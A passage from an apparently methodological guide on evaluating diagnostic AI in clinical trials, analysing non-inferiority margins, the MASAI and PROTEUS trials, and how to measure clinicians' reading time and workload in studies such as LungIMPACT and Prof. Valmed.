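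- state the hypotheses and the margin, with the reasons for choosing it
- explain whether the participants, control treatment and outcomes resemble those in the trials that established the control treatment
- state whether the sample size was calculated for non-inferiority, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided
- interpret the result in relation to the non-inferiority hypothesis, preferably with a figure showing the interval and the margin

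Diagnosis has no exact counterpart to the comparison with earlier trials. The closest is evidence that the clinician-only arm performed about as well as clinicians do in routine practice.

Researchers nearly always state the margin but often give no reason for it. Schiller et al. (2012) checked 209 reports of non-inferiority and equivalence trials and found a margin in 94% of them but a justification in about a quarter. *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found a margin in 98% and a justification in 45%. The most common justification was clinical judgement, often described vaguely. A more recent review, *Non-Inferiority Trials: A Systematic Review on Methodological Quality and Reporting Standards*, found justifications in about half of the articles.

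In studies of diagnostic AI, a margin of 5 points has become something of a convention, and researchers often justify it by precedent rather than by what it would mean for patients. The researchers in the breast screening study agreed on it before they began and called it stringent compared with earlier work. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British evaluation of mammogram software in which the researchers considered the traditional 10 points too large. They chose 5, conceded that it was "potentially still too large", and called for discussion of what loss would be acceptable before future evaluations.

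For the invented clinic, a short but usable justification might read: "Clinicians without AI miss 20 cases per 1,000 patients. A panel of patients and clinicians would accept up to 5 more if reading time fell by at least a third. At 10% prevalence, this gives a margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity. The panel would accept up to 18 more false alarms, which gives a margin of 2 percentage points for specificity."

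## Two non-inferiority trials in detail: breast screening and stress echocardiography

MASAI, in Swedish breast screening, and PROTEUS, in British heart clinics, both set a non-inferiority margin in advance. The estimate in both trials favoured the AI-assisted arm, but only MASAI met its margin. Although both trials were large, MASAI's result depended on only 175 women whose cancers screening had not detected, and PROTEUS's on 102 heart patients who had severe disease or a later cardiac event.

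### How MASAI divided the reading

Women who came for a mammogram at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 entered the trial unless they opted out, as 172 of 106,106 did. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening.

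In the AI-assisted arm, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists switched on only after reading the image without them. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of that group, so they were not just following the software.

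Showing the score was a deliberate attempt to bias the radiologists. The researchers hoped that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The scores did separate the women well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, give these figures for the AI-assisted arm among the first 80,033 women in the trial:

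| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the detected cancers. The table cannot show how many cancers a single radiologist missed among women with low scores. Missing these cancers was the main danger of the procedure, so the researchers made interval cancers the primary endpoint. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if AI-assisted screening was detecting only 3 cancers per 1,000 women; the actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

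### The interval cancer result

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result of MASAI in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI support, a ratio of 1.20. The upper limit of the interval was below this, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

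The interval can be reproduced from two numbers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 women in the AI-assisted arm and 93 in the other had an interval cancer. For rare events in arms of nearly equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151.

The limits are therefore 0.88 × e^(−1.96 × 0.151) = 0.65 and 0.88 × e^(1.96 × 0.151) = 1.18. The number of women screened hardly affects them. The same 82 and 93 cancers among a million women would have given the same interval.

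The upper limit was just below the non-inferiority margin. If the AI-assisted arm had had 84 interval cancers among its 53,043 women instead of 82, the limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The non-inferiority margin corresponds to about 0.35 more per 1,000. The researchers chose this margin with the saving in radiologists' work in mind, and measured that saving separately.

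The published p-value of 0.41 is from a test of whether the two interval cancer rates differ, and the difference is not significant. For non-inferiority, the null hypothesis is that AI support causes at least 20% more interval cancers, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02.

Publicity for the trial overstated the result. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), described the 12% reduction in interval cancers as a clinically relevant improvement. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact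 in Reducing*).

### MASAI's chance of passing

MASAI was also poorly powered to show non-inferiority if AI support made no difference. If the true rates were equal and each arm had about 93 interval cancers, the standard error of the log ratio would be √(2/93) = 0.147. The upper confidence limit would then be below 1.20 only if the observed ratio were below 0.90, which means the AI-assisted arm would need at least 10% fewer interval cancers by chance. That would happen about 24% of the time.

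| True ratio of interval cancer rates | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 24% |
| 0.88 | 53% |
| 0.80 | 74% |
| 0.77 | 81% |

Lång and colleagues, by contrast, expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. They started from the interval cancer rate in the existing programme but did not state the ratio they expected when describing the calculation. They cannot have assumed equal rates under the usual rule, because 80% power would then require about 472 interval cancers per arm, or 9.4 per 1,000 women, which is more than five times the rate that occurred.

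One explanation is that the researchers expected AI to reduce interval cancers, as Lång told AuntMinnieEurope when the trial began (*Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*). In an earlier study, software had correctly marked about 20% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. If radiologists had acted on every such mark, the true ratio would have been about 0.80 and the power 74%, not far from the planned figure.

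Another explanation is a looser definition of success. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval cancer rate "not more than 20% larger" with AI. Read literally, this applies to the observed ratio rather than its confidence interval. The trial would meet this condition about 89% of the time if the two procedures were equally good, and about half the time if the interval cancer rate were truly 20% higher with AI. The published result also meets the stricter condition on the confidence interval, so the ambiguity did not affect the verdict.

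A trial that copied MASAI's design to test an AI procedure exactly as good as double reading would have about a 75% chance of failing to show non-inferiority. This low power matters for planning future trials, but it does not undermine a trial that has shown non-inferiority, because the confidence interval already reflects the small number of events.

### Higher sensitivity and 65 extra cancers

The evidence that AI support improved screening is stronger for cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms, with 772 false alarms with AI support and 765 without.

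The gain was larger than in the first 80,033 women, where the ratio was 1.2. Subtracting the earlier counts leaves about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without it among the later women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and trust it more. That is plausible, but chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two periods (*p* is about 0.16).

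Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. These figures come from dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

- With AI support, 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%.
- With double reading, 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

The two denominators differ. Randomisation should have given the arms about the same number of cancers, but researchers counted 420 in the AI-assisted arm and 355 in the other, an excess of 65, or 18% (interval 2% to 36%). The AI-assisted arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. The rest were cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused trouble.

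This excess inflates the gain in sensitivity. If the two arms really had the same rate of cancer, the AI-assisted arm had about 356 cancers and missed 82, a sensitivity of 77%. The gain over double reading would then be about 3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

The types of cancer found with AI support are partly reassuring about overdiagnosis. The main worry is low-grade in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, and radiologists found three cases in each arm. With AI support they found more in situ cancers of high grade (32 against 20) and intermediate grade (29 against 20). Among invasive cancers, the biggest increase was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 without AI support to 100 with it. Some women with these slow-growing cancers may have had treatment they did not need.

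Counting only large cancers gives a fairer comparison, because overdiagnosis is much less likely to affect them. Across screen-detected and interval cancers, 82 women in the AI-assisted arm and 96 in the other had a tumour larger than 2 cm or a more advanced one. That is 15% fewer, with a confidence interval from 37% fewer to 14% more. The most encouraging result for interval cancers was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 in the AI-assisted arm and 59 in the other, but the confidence interval ran from 51% fewer to 8% more.

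The next screening round should help to show whether AI support brings diagnoses forward or leads to overdiagnosis. If it brings them forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in these women in that round, whereas overdiagnosis would not reduce the number. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers plan to study the next round and the longer-term rate of advanced cancer.

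### Forty-four per cent fewer readings

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-assisted arm and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44.2%. The total includes consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case. Almost all of it can be rebuilt from the published counts:

| Source of readings | AI-assisted arm | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of every mammogram | 53,043 | 52,872 |
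| Second reading | 3,800 with a score of 10, and 368 without a score | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings, two readings each | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Total | 61,257 | 109,660 |

The reduction in readings comes almost entirely from removing second readings, so it depends on whether the clinic previously had two radiologists read each mammogram. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, this procedure would increase the number of readings by about 7%.

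The researchers counted readings but did not time them. Lång and colleagues estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work among the first 80,033 women, assuming 50 readings an hour with or without AI. A lone radiologist who has to weigh the AI's score and marks may well take longer per reading. In the full trial, readings with AI would have had to take 79% longer, on average, to cancel out the saving.

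### Where the MASAI result applies

MASAI could not show which part of its procedure helped, because it introduced the score, the marks and the change from two readers to one at the same time and had no arm with a single reader working without AI. The researchers are now running the software on the control group's mammograms to see how radiologists treated high-risk and low-risk images without knowing the score.

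The women all lived in one part of Sweden, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read their mammograms. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Only two of the 16 radiologists had five years' experience or less, and an inexperienced radiologist reading alone might miss more cancers. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial. In a programme with a much higher recall rate, the software's marks might have a different effect on false alarms.

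These limits have not stopped adoption. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI support in screening.

### The design of PROTEUS

In stress echocardiography, a clinician compares ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress, looking for parts of the muscle that move poorly because a narrowed artery limits their blood supply. Patients who seem to have severe narrowing may go on to angiography, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart. EchoGo Pro, made by the Oxford company Ultromics, analyses ultrasound images and reports a high or low probability of severe disease.

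*PROTEUS Study* (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's plan. Patients at up to 20 hospitals would have the usual scan, and a computer would randomly decide whether the clinician received the AI report, normally within 15 to 20 minutes. The software would also analyse the control patients' images, but the company, Ultromics, would not send those reports to the clinicians. Ultromics staff would check the software's outlines of the heart, so the trial tested the software together with this human check.

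The primary endpoint was the accuracy of referrals to angiography, measured by AUROC. A referral was correct if angiography showed disease severe enough for a stent or bypass surgery. A decision not to refer was wrong if, within six months, the patient died or had an acute coronary event such as a heart attack. The non-inferiority margin was 0.05 in AUROC.

### A better estimate that still failed

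Upton, Akerman and colleagues published the *PROTEUS* result in October 2024. Of 2,341 randomised patients, 2,213 completed six months of follow-up. Clinicians referred 85 patients for angiography, and 61 of them had significant disease. Of the patients they did not refer, 41 had a coronary event or died.

The AUROC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, a difference of 0.09 (figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.39. PROTEUS did not show non-inferiority because that interval includes losses far larger than the 0.05 margin, although the best estimate was a gain. The trial therefore did not establish whether the software is safe or harms patients.

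The published AUROCs are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Medical Xpress' *Large trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024), a release from the European Society of Cardiology, gives the counts in each arm, which allow a check:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, severe disease found | 27 | 34 |
| Referred, no severe disease | 9 | 15 |
| Not referred, later event | 22 | 19 |
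| Sensitivity | 55.1% | 64.2% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Published AUROC | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Referral is a yes-or-no decision, so its AUROC should equal the average of sensitivity and specificity in the table, which is 0.81 with AI, not 0.63. The published AUROCs almost equal the sensitivities, and the difference between the AUROCs almost equals the sensitivity gain of 9.1 points (interval −21.8 to 39.6). Specificity seems to have hardly entered the calculation, although Woodward and colleagues planned an ordinary ROC analysis, which would have included it.

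Another oddity is that the control arm's AUROC interval, 0.33 to 0.80, matches the one printed for the AI-assisted arm's sensitivity, 33.3% to 80.0%. The two arms' sensitivity intervals may have been swapped.

The result could depend on the method. If AUROC is calculated as the average of sensitivity and specificity, and half of the followed patients were in each arm, the difference in AUROC is 0.04 (95% interval −0.053 to 0.137). PROTEUS would still have narrowly failed against its margin of 0.05. With a one-sided 5% test, which the protocol seems to describe, the lower limit would have been −0.037 and the trial would have passed. These intervals ignore differences between hospitals, which would make them wider. Even a pass would have meant little, because a margin of 0.05 on this AUROC is very lenient towards missed disease.

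### Why PROTEUS had too little information

In an account of *PROTEUS* on the Ultromics website (Upton), the company's chief executive blames the trial's failure mainly on a low referral rate. The team had expected clinicians to refer about 15% of patients, as in an earlier British study, but reports that they referred about 8%. The analysis includes even fewer referrals, 85, or about 4% of the patients followed.

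Too few referrals are only part of the explanation. The planners assumed one diseased patient for every 12 healthy ones, so a trial of 2,500 should have had about 96 diseased patients per arm. PROTEUS had 49 in one arm and 53 in the other. The planners also assumed an AUROC of 0.95 in both arms, based on a reader study. At that level clinicians make few mistakes, so chance differences between the arms are small. In practice, clinicians identified only about 60% of the diseased patients. With that sensitivity in both arms, the trial would have had only about a 29% chance of showing non-inferiority, even with 96 diseased patients per arm.

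The sample size may also have been too small under the planners' own assumptions. They calculated that the trial needed 1,534 patients in total. Under the same assumptions, a common approximation for the variance of an AUROC gives 1,534 patients in each arm, 118 of them diseased. For a margin of 0.04, the approximation again gives the protocol's total as the number needed in each arm. The calculation seems to have allowed for chance variation in only one arm.

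The planners scheduled a check on the share of diseased patients after the first 750 had enrolled, which could have led to a larger trial. The final ratio was nearly 21 healthy patients to each diseased one, and enrolment ended slightly below the target of 2,500.

### The change of endpoint and the sponsor's role

The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *PROTEUS* (2021), records a new primary outcome on 26 May 2022, more than six months after the first patient enrolled. The original primary outcome was whether patients had received appropriate management after six months. The researchers made it a secondary outcome and replaced it with the AUROC for referrals.

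Changing the endpoint during a trial is a warning sign, because researchers may have seen which outcome is going well. In this case the old endpoint would probably have been easier to meet. If it had been the share of patients managed appropriately, the counts above give about 97% in each arm, with an interval for the difference from roughly −1.7 to 1.1 percentage points, so the AI-assisted arm would have easily met a 5-point margin. Even a clinic that referred nobody would have managed about 95% of patients appropriately, because so few had severe disease. The new endpoint was a better test, although the researchers should have chosen it before enrolling anyone.

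Ultromics, which sells the software, sponsored the trial and was responsible for its design, data collection, analysis and report. Several of the researchers worked for the company. Public funders paid for the trial, an independent committee oversaw it, and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know what the AI had reported. These safeguards help, but they don't cover choices made in the analysis, such as how to calculate the AUROC. An independent statistician with access to the data would have helped. In MASAI, public and charitable funders paid for the research and had no part in the analysis.

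Although the trial failed, Upton and colleagues report a possible benefit at hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms, and the release carried by Medical Xpress mentioned less experienced clinicians in its headline. A benefit for these groups is plausible, since an earlier reader study found that the software helped the weakest readers most. But the protocol listed nine kinds of subgroup analysis. If the software helped nobody and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Upton calls the subgroup results hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

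### Different ways of finding missed disease

The MASAI researchers looked for interval cancers, the trial's primary endpoint, in every woman, regardless of the decision made at screening. A cancer that causes a lump a year later does so whether or not software read the mammogram. Cancers that stayed hidden throughout follow-up were not counted in either arm.

In PROTEUS, the definition of disease depended on referral. A patient with a severely narrowed artery counted as diseased if a clinician sent them for angiography, but as healthy if they were not referred and had no events for six months. This is a form of verification bias, and it favours whichever arm refers more people. If the AI had led clinicians to refer seven more patients with severe but stable disease, without preventing any missed events, sensitivity would have risen from 27/49 (55%) to 34/56 (61%), which is more than half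 of the gain observed in PROTEUS.

A planner could avoid this by giving the same further test to every patient, or at least to a random sample. For heart disease, a CT scan of the arteries would be less invasive than angiography. Alternatively, the trial could count later events in all patients, in the same way whether or not a clinician referred them. That would be a fairer endpoint, but there would be few events.

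### Sizing a trial by events

| | MASAI | PROTEUS |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 105,934 | 2,341 |
| Primary endpoint | Interval cancer rate | AUROC for referral to angiography |
| Cases that determined the precision | 175 interval cancers | 102 patients with severe disease or a later event |
| Check for missed disease | Two years of follow-up for interval cancers | Six months of medical records |
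| Margin | Ratio of 1.20 | Loss of 0.05 |
| Result | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | +0.09 (−0.22 to 0.39) |
| Verdict | Non-inferior | Inconclusive |

MASAI had 45 times as many participants as PROTEUS but less than twice as many informative cases. Planners should therefore first work out how many events each arm needs, then convert that into a number of participants. The formula for a margin on the ratio of detection rates, 2 × 7.85 / (ln *r*)², also works for interval cancers if *r* is the highest acceptable ratio and the true rates are again assumed equal.

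| Highest acceptable ratio | Events per arm | Women per arm at MASAI's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 472 | 268,000 |
| 1.3 | 228 | 130,000 |
| 1.5 | 96 | 54,000 |

A trial of MASAI's size is therefore suited to ruling out a 50% increase in interval cancers, or a smaller increase if the planners have good reason to expect AI to reduce them.

For PROTEUS, if clinicians identify 60% of diseased patients in both arms, a margin of 0.05 on the average of sensitivity and specificity requires about 377 diseased patients per arm. At the trial's observed disease rate, that means about 8,200 patients per arm, seven times as many as it randomised to each.

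The event rate used for the conversion should be a cautious estimate based on recent patients at the participating hospitals. MASAI could not have kept enrolling until enough events had occurred, because interval cancers appear too slowly. Its enrolment ended in December 2022, four months before its first participants had completed two years of follow-up, so recruiting more women after counting the interval cancers would have meant reopening the trial. A screening trial with a slow endpoint has to build in spare capacity from the start, for example by recruiting in several countries under a common protocol.

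## Measuring assessment time and workload

A hospital that accepts a possible small loss of accuracy does so to save clinicians' time, so a non-inferiority trial has to measure time as carefully as diagnosis. Researchers can often find a saving if they time only the step that the AI speeds up, but whether the hospital saves time overall also depends on the rest of the work, including any that the AI creates.

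### What researchers can count

| Measure | How researchers record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Time stamps from the viewing software, an observer with a stopwatch, or clinicians' own estimates | The clock runs while the clinician takes a phone call; estimates reflect what clinicians think of the tool |
| Readings per patient | A count from the reading system | A ten-second reading counts the same as a ten-minute one |
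| Cases per session | Completed cases in a scheduled half-day | The count depends on how many patients were waiting and how difficult they were |
| Delay to diagnosis | Dates in hospital records | Most of the delay may have nothing to do with the AI |
| Mental effort | A questionnaire straight after the session | Clinicians know whether they had the AI |

Time per case and cases per session can give very different estimates of the same workload. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report that radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme took a median of 25 seconds to read a mammogram. That pace would give 144 readings an hour, but an older European guideline recommends 60. Reading times leave out radiologists' pauses and related work.

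Researchers often measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A lower score can mean that the AI made the work easier or that clinicians stopped checking its answers. To tell these apart, researchers also need to know how clinicians performed on cases where the AI was wrong.

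People may also behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. A radiologist in a timed study may ignore the phone or take unusual care. Much of this effect would cancel out if it were equal in both arms, but clinicians who want the new tool to succeed may work faster when they have it. Collecting times from routine records over many months reduces the problem.

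### Idle screens

The Norwegian software started its clock when a radiologist opened a woman's examination and stopped it when the radiologist entered a score. The 441,276 recorded readings lasted from 0 seconds to 4 hours 47 minutes. Hovda and colleagues assumed that any reading over 10 minutes meant an interruption or a forgotten log-out, and discarded those 2,792 readings, which were 0.6% of the total but accounted for about 15% of the recorded time. This lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds and left the median at 25.

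In a small trial, one very long reading can decide the result. In an arm with 500 readings, the longest Norwegian reading would have added 34 seconds to the average, which is more than a typical reading takes.

A cut-off for long reading times is reasonable, but researchers should fix it before they see the data, apply it to both arms and report the results with and without it. Some long readings are real work, such as when a radiologist spends 12 minutes on a normal-looking scan because they cannot see why the software has marked it. A 10-minute cut-off would exclude this extra time, which the trial should measure.

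### Why analysts use a log scale

Reading times usually include many short readings and a few very long ones. AI also often shortens times proportionally, saving seconds on an easy scan and minutes on a hard one. Analysts therefore take the logarithm of each time, average the logarithms and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean. They compare the arms by the ratio of their geometric means. A ratio of 0.80 means a typical time was 20% shorter with AI.

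Suppose 100 readings without AI take 40 seconds each. With AI, 99 readings take 30 seconds, and during the last one the radiologist leaves the room and the clock runs for 4,000 seconds. The ordinary average is 40 seconds without AI and 69.7 seconds with it, so the AI seems to slow reading by 74%. The geometric mean with AI is

*e*^((99 × ln 30 + ln 4,000) / 100) = 31.5 seconds,

which is 21% below 40 seconds and close to the 25% saved on every uninterrupted reading.

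Analysing reading times on the log scale can also obscure an increase in total reading time. Suppose that without AI 90 easy scans take 30 seconds each and 10 hard ones take 300. With AI, the easy scans take 20 seconds and the hard ones 450, because radiologists stop to consider the software's marks. The geometric mean falls by 28%, from 37.8 to 27.3 seconds, but the total time rises from 95 to 105 minutes. Something like this could happen in practice, since in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists with AI spent less time on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal than on the others.

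Staffing depends on total hours, so a trial should report the arithmetic mean as well, even if the main test uses logarithms.

### Times that readers estimate themselves

NV-Reason-CT is an NVIDIA AI model that interprets chest and abdominal CT scans and drafts reports. In *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists with at least ten years' experience interpreted ten scans. They read each scan first without AI and then, after a short distraction, reviewed it with the model's reasoning and a draft report, which they could copy and edit. The average reported time fell by 50%, from 26.25 minutes without AI to 13.13 minutes with it.

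When the radiologists read the scan a second time, they already knew what was on it. If another unaided reading and a rewritten report would have taken 15 minutes, the AI saved about 2 minutes and the rest of the saving came from familiarity with the scan. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that recall and reading order may have influenced the benefits, and they describe the results as preliminary perceptions. Novak and colleagues' study of head scans also had a fixed order, with a two-week gap between readings, and reading time fell by only 10%.

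Reviews of AI in medical imaging also give reasons to doubt large time savings. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, found that 67% of the 33 studies that measured time reported a reduction. But their three meta-analyses, covering 12 studies, showed no significant effect. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, reports 22 studies with better efficiency, 7 with no change and 2 with worse. These counts don't show how much time was saved, and researchers who find a saving may be more likely to publish it.

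### Prof. Valmed: faster, with accuracy unsettled

Prof. Valmed is an LLM-based system for doctors that gained European clearance in March 2025. Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written rheumatology cases either with it or in their usual way (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). The cases were Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

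| | With Prof. Valmed | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct top diagnosis | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The time saving is better supported than the one for NV-Reason-CT because it comes from comparing randomised groups (*p* < 0.001). The NV-Reason-CT saving came from comparing the same readers before and after they had the AI.

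The trial does not show that physicians were just as accurate with the tool in less than half the time. The percentages fit 42 correct top diagnoses out of 126 with the tool and 42 out of 120 without it. The difference is −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −13.5 to +10.2. At the lower end, physicians would make over a third fewer correct diagnoses with the tool. An interval that accounted for each physician contributing three answers would probably be wider.

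These results would not have shown non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points, or even 10. The trial's registration, copied by Syfrah (2025), lists no margin and describes a test of whether the tool improves diagnosis. With a 5-point margin and 35% accuracy in both arms, the researchers would have needed about 1,430 diagnoses per arm, or 477 physicians with three cases each, before allowing for clustering. If they had tested accuracy first and burden second, they could not have made a formal claim about time.

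Three cases are also very few. A system that always solved one of them and never the other two would score 33.3%, which is what Prof. Valmed scored on its own. With three other diseases, the comparison could have come out quite differently.

Physicians may save some of the time by checking less. In the AI-assisted arm, their accuracy rose from 22% before they used the tool to 33% afterwards, but their average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%. Knitza and colleagues' exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance on the AI.

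An LLM can also slow people down. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), students with an LLM were more accurate than students without one, but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

### Where saved time reappears

Checking an AI's draft can take as long as writing the document. In a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 physicians either edited LLM drafts or wrote from scratch. Editing took about a minute less per discharge summary (interval: 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more). For referrals, editing took longer than writing from scratch.

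In screening, time saved on reading can also be lost to extra consensus discussions and recalls, when women come back for further tests. Hovda and colleagues allow 1 minute for a reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a consensus discussion and 60 minutes for a recall. On these figures, one extra recall cancels the time saved by avoiding 60 readings.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, discusses 7.2% of them and recalls 3.2%, the rates in Norway in 2024. Suppose AI then replaces the second reader for 90% of the women, and the recall rate rises to 3.8%.

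| Radiologists' minutes | Double reading | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 20,000 | 11,000 | −9,000 |
| Consensus discussions | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Recalls | 19,200 | 22,800 | +3,600 |
| Total | 48,200 | 42,800 | −5,400 |

The programme does 45% fewer readings but saves only 11% of its screening work. If the remaining readings also took 20% longer because radiologists had to consider the AI's marks, the saving would drop to 7%. Without that slowdown, a recall rate of 4.7% would cancel the saving.

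The design almost entirely determines how many readings are saved, but the number of recalls varies by chance. If these results had come from two randomised arms of 10,000 women each, the interval for the 60 extra recalls would be about 9 to 111, and the net saving could be between about 2,300 and 8,500 minutes.

The workload estimate also depends on how long a recall visit takes. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a radiologist can see 20 recalled women a day, or one every 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the extra recalls in the example would take 1,440 minutes instead of 3,600. A trial should time these visits at its own hospitals.

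AI's effect on recalls depends on its role. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, recalls fell by 11% when AI sorted mammograms by risk. When AI replaced one reader, the effect ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, and the extreme results came from studies in which a flag from either reader was enough for a recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found that adding AI as an extra reader increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%, and estimated that using it as the second reader for some of the women would instead cut workload by 44%.

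*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving in readings depends on the chosen risk threshold, so the 44% fall in MASAI was likewise partly a choice. On the Norwegian time estimates, MASAI saved about 810 hours of reading and added only about 80 hours of recall visits, nearly all of them for extra cancers.

Even a large cut in reading time can free only a small share of a department's time. Norwegian radiologists spend 6.5 working years a year reading screening mammograms, about 9% of their total time, so halving that would free 4.5%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 saved by halving reading time.

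### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by changing the order in which radiologists and reporting radiographers read chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners requested at five NHS trusts in England. The researchers randomised days, and on prioritisation days software called qXR alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report them immediately. Because qXR marked abnormalities in both arms, the trial measured the effect of the alerts rather than the effect of having AI.

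The researchers did not ask patients for individual consent, partly because asking could have led staff to scrutinise the images more than usual. They took the times from routine records and analysed them on a log scale.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation | Ratio of geometric means (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
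| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

If reporting time had been the primary endpoint, the trial would have been a clear success, and a supplier could have advertised 27% faster reporting, although patients gained nothing measurable. Even if every later step had moved forward too, the 13 hours saved would have shortened the time to diagnosis by only about 1%. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting," Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. England's recommended pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the trial met that target.

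Fast reporting can shorten the time to diagnosis when the next step is ready. In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

Endpoints closer to the patient are estimated less precisely. Only 558 people in LungIMPACT had lung cancer, and the confidence interval for time to diagnosis includes a reduction of up to 17%. The trial was designed to detect a reduction from 63 to 53 days, or 16%, so the result does not quite exclude that effect. The researchers' statement that prioritisation conclusively had no impact is therefore a little too strong for time to diagnosis.

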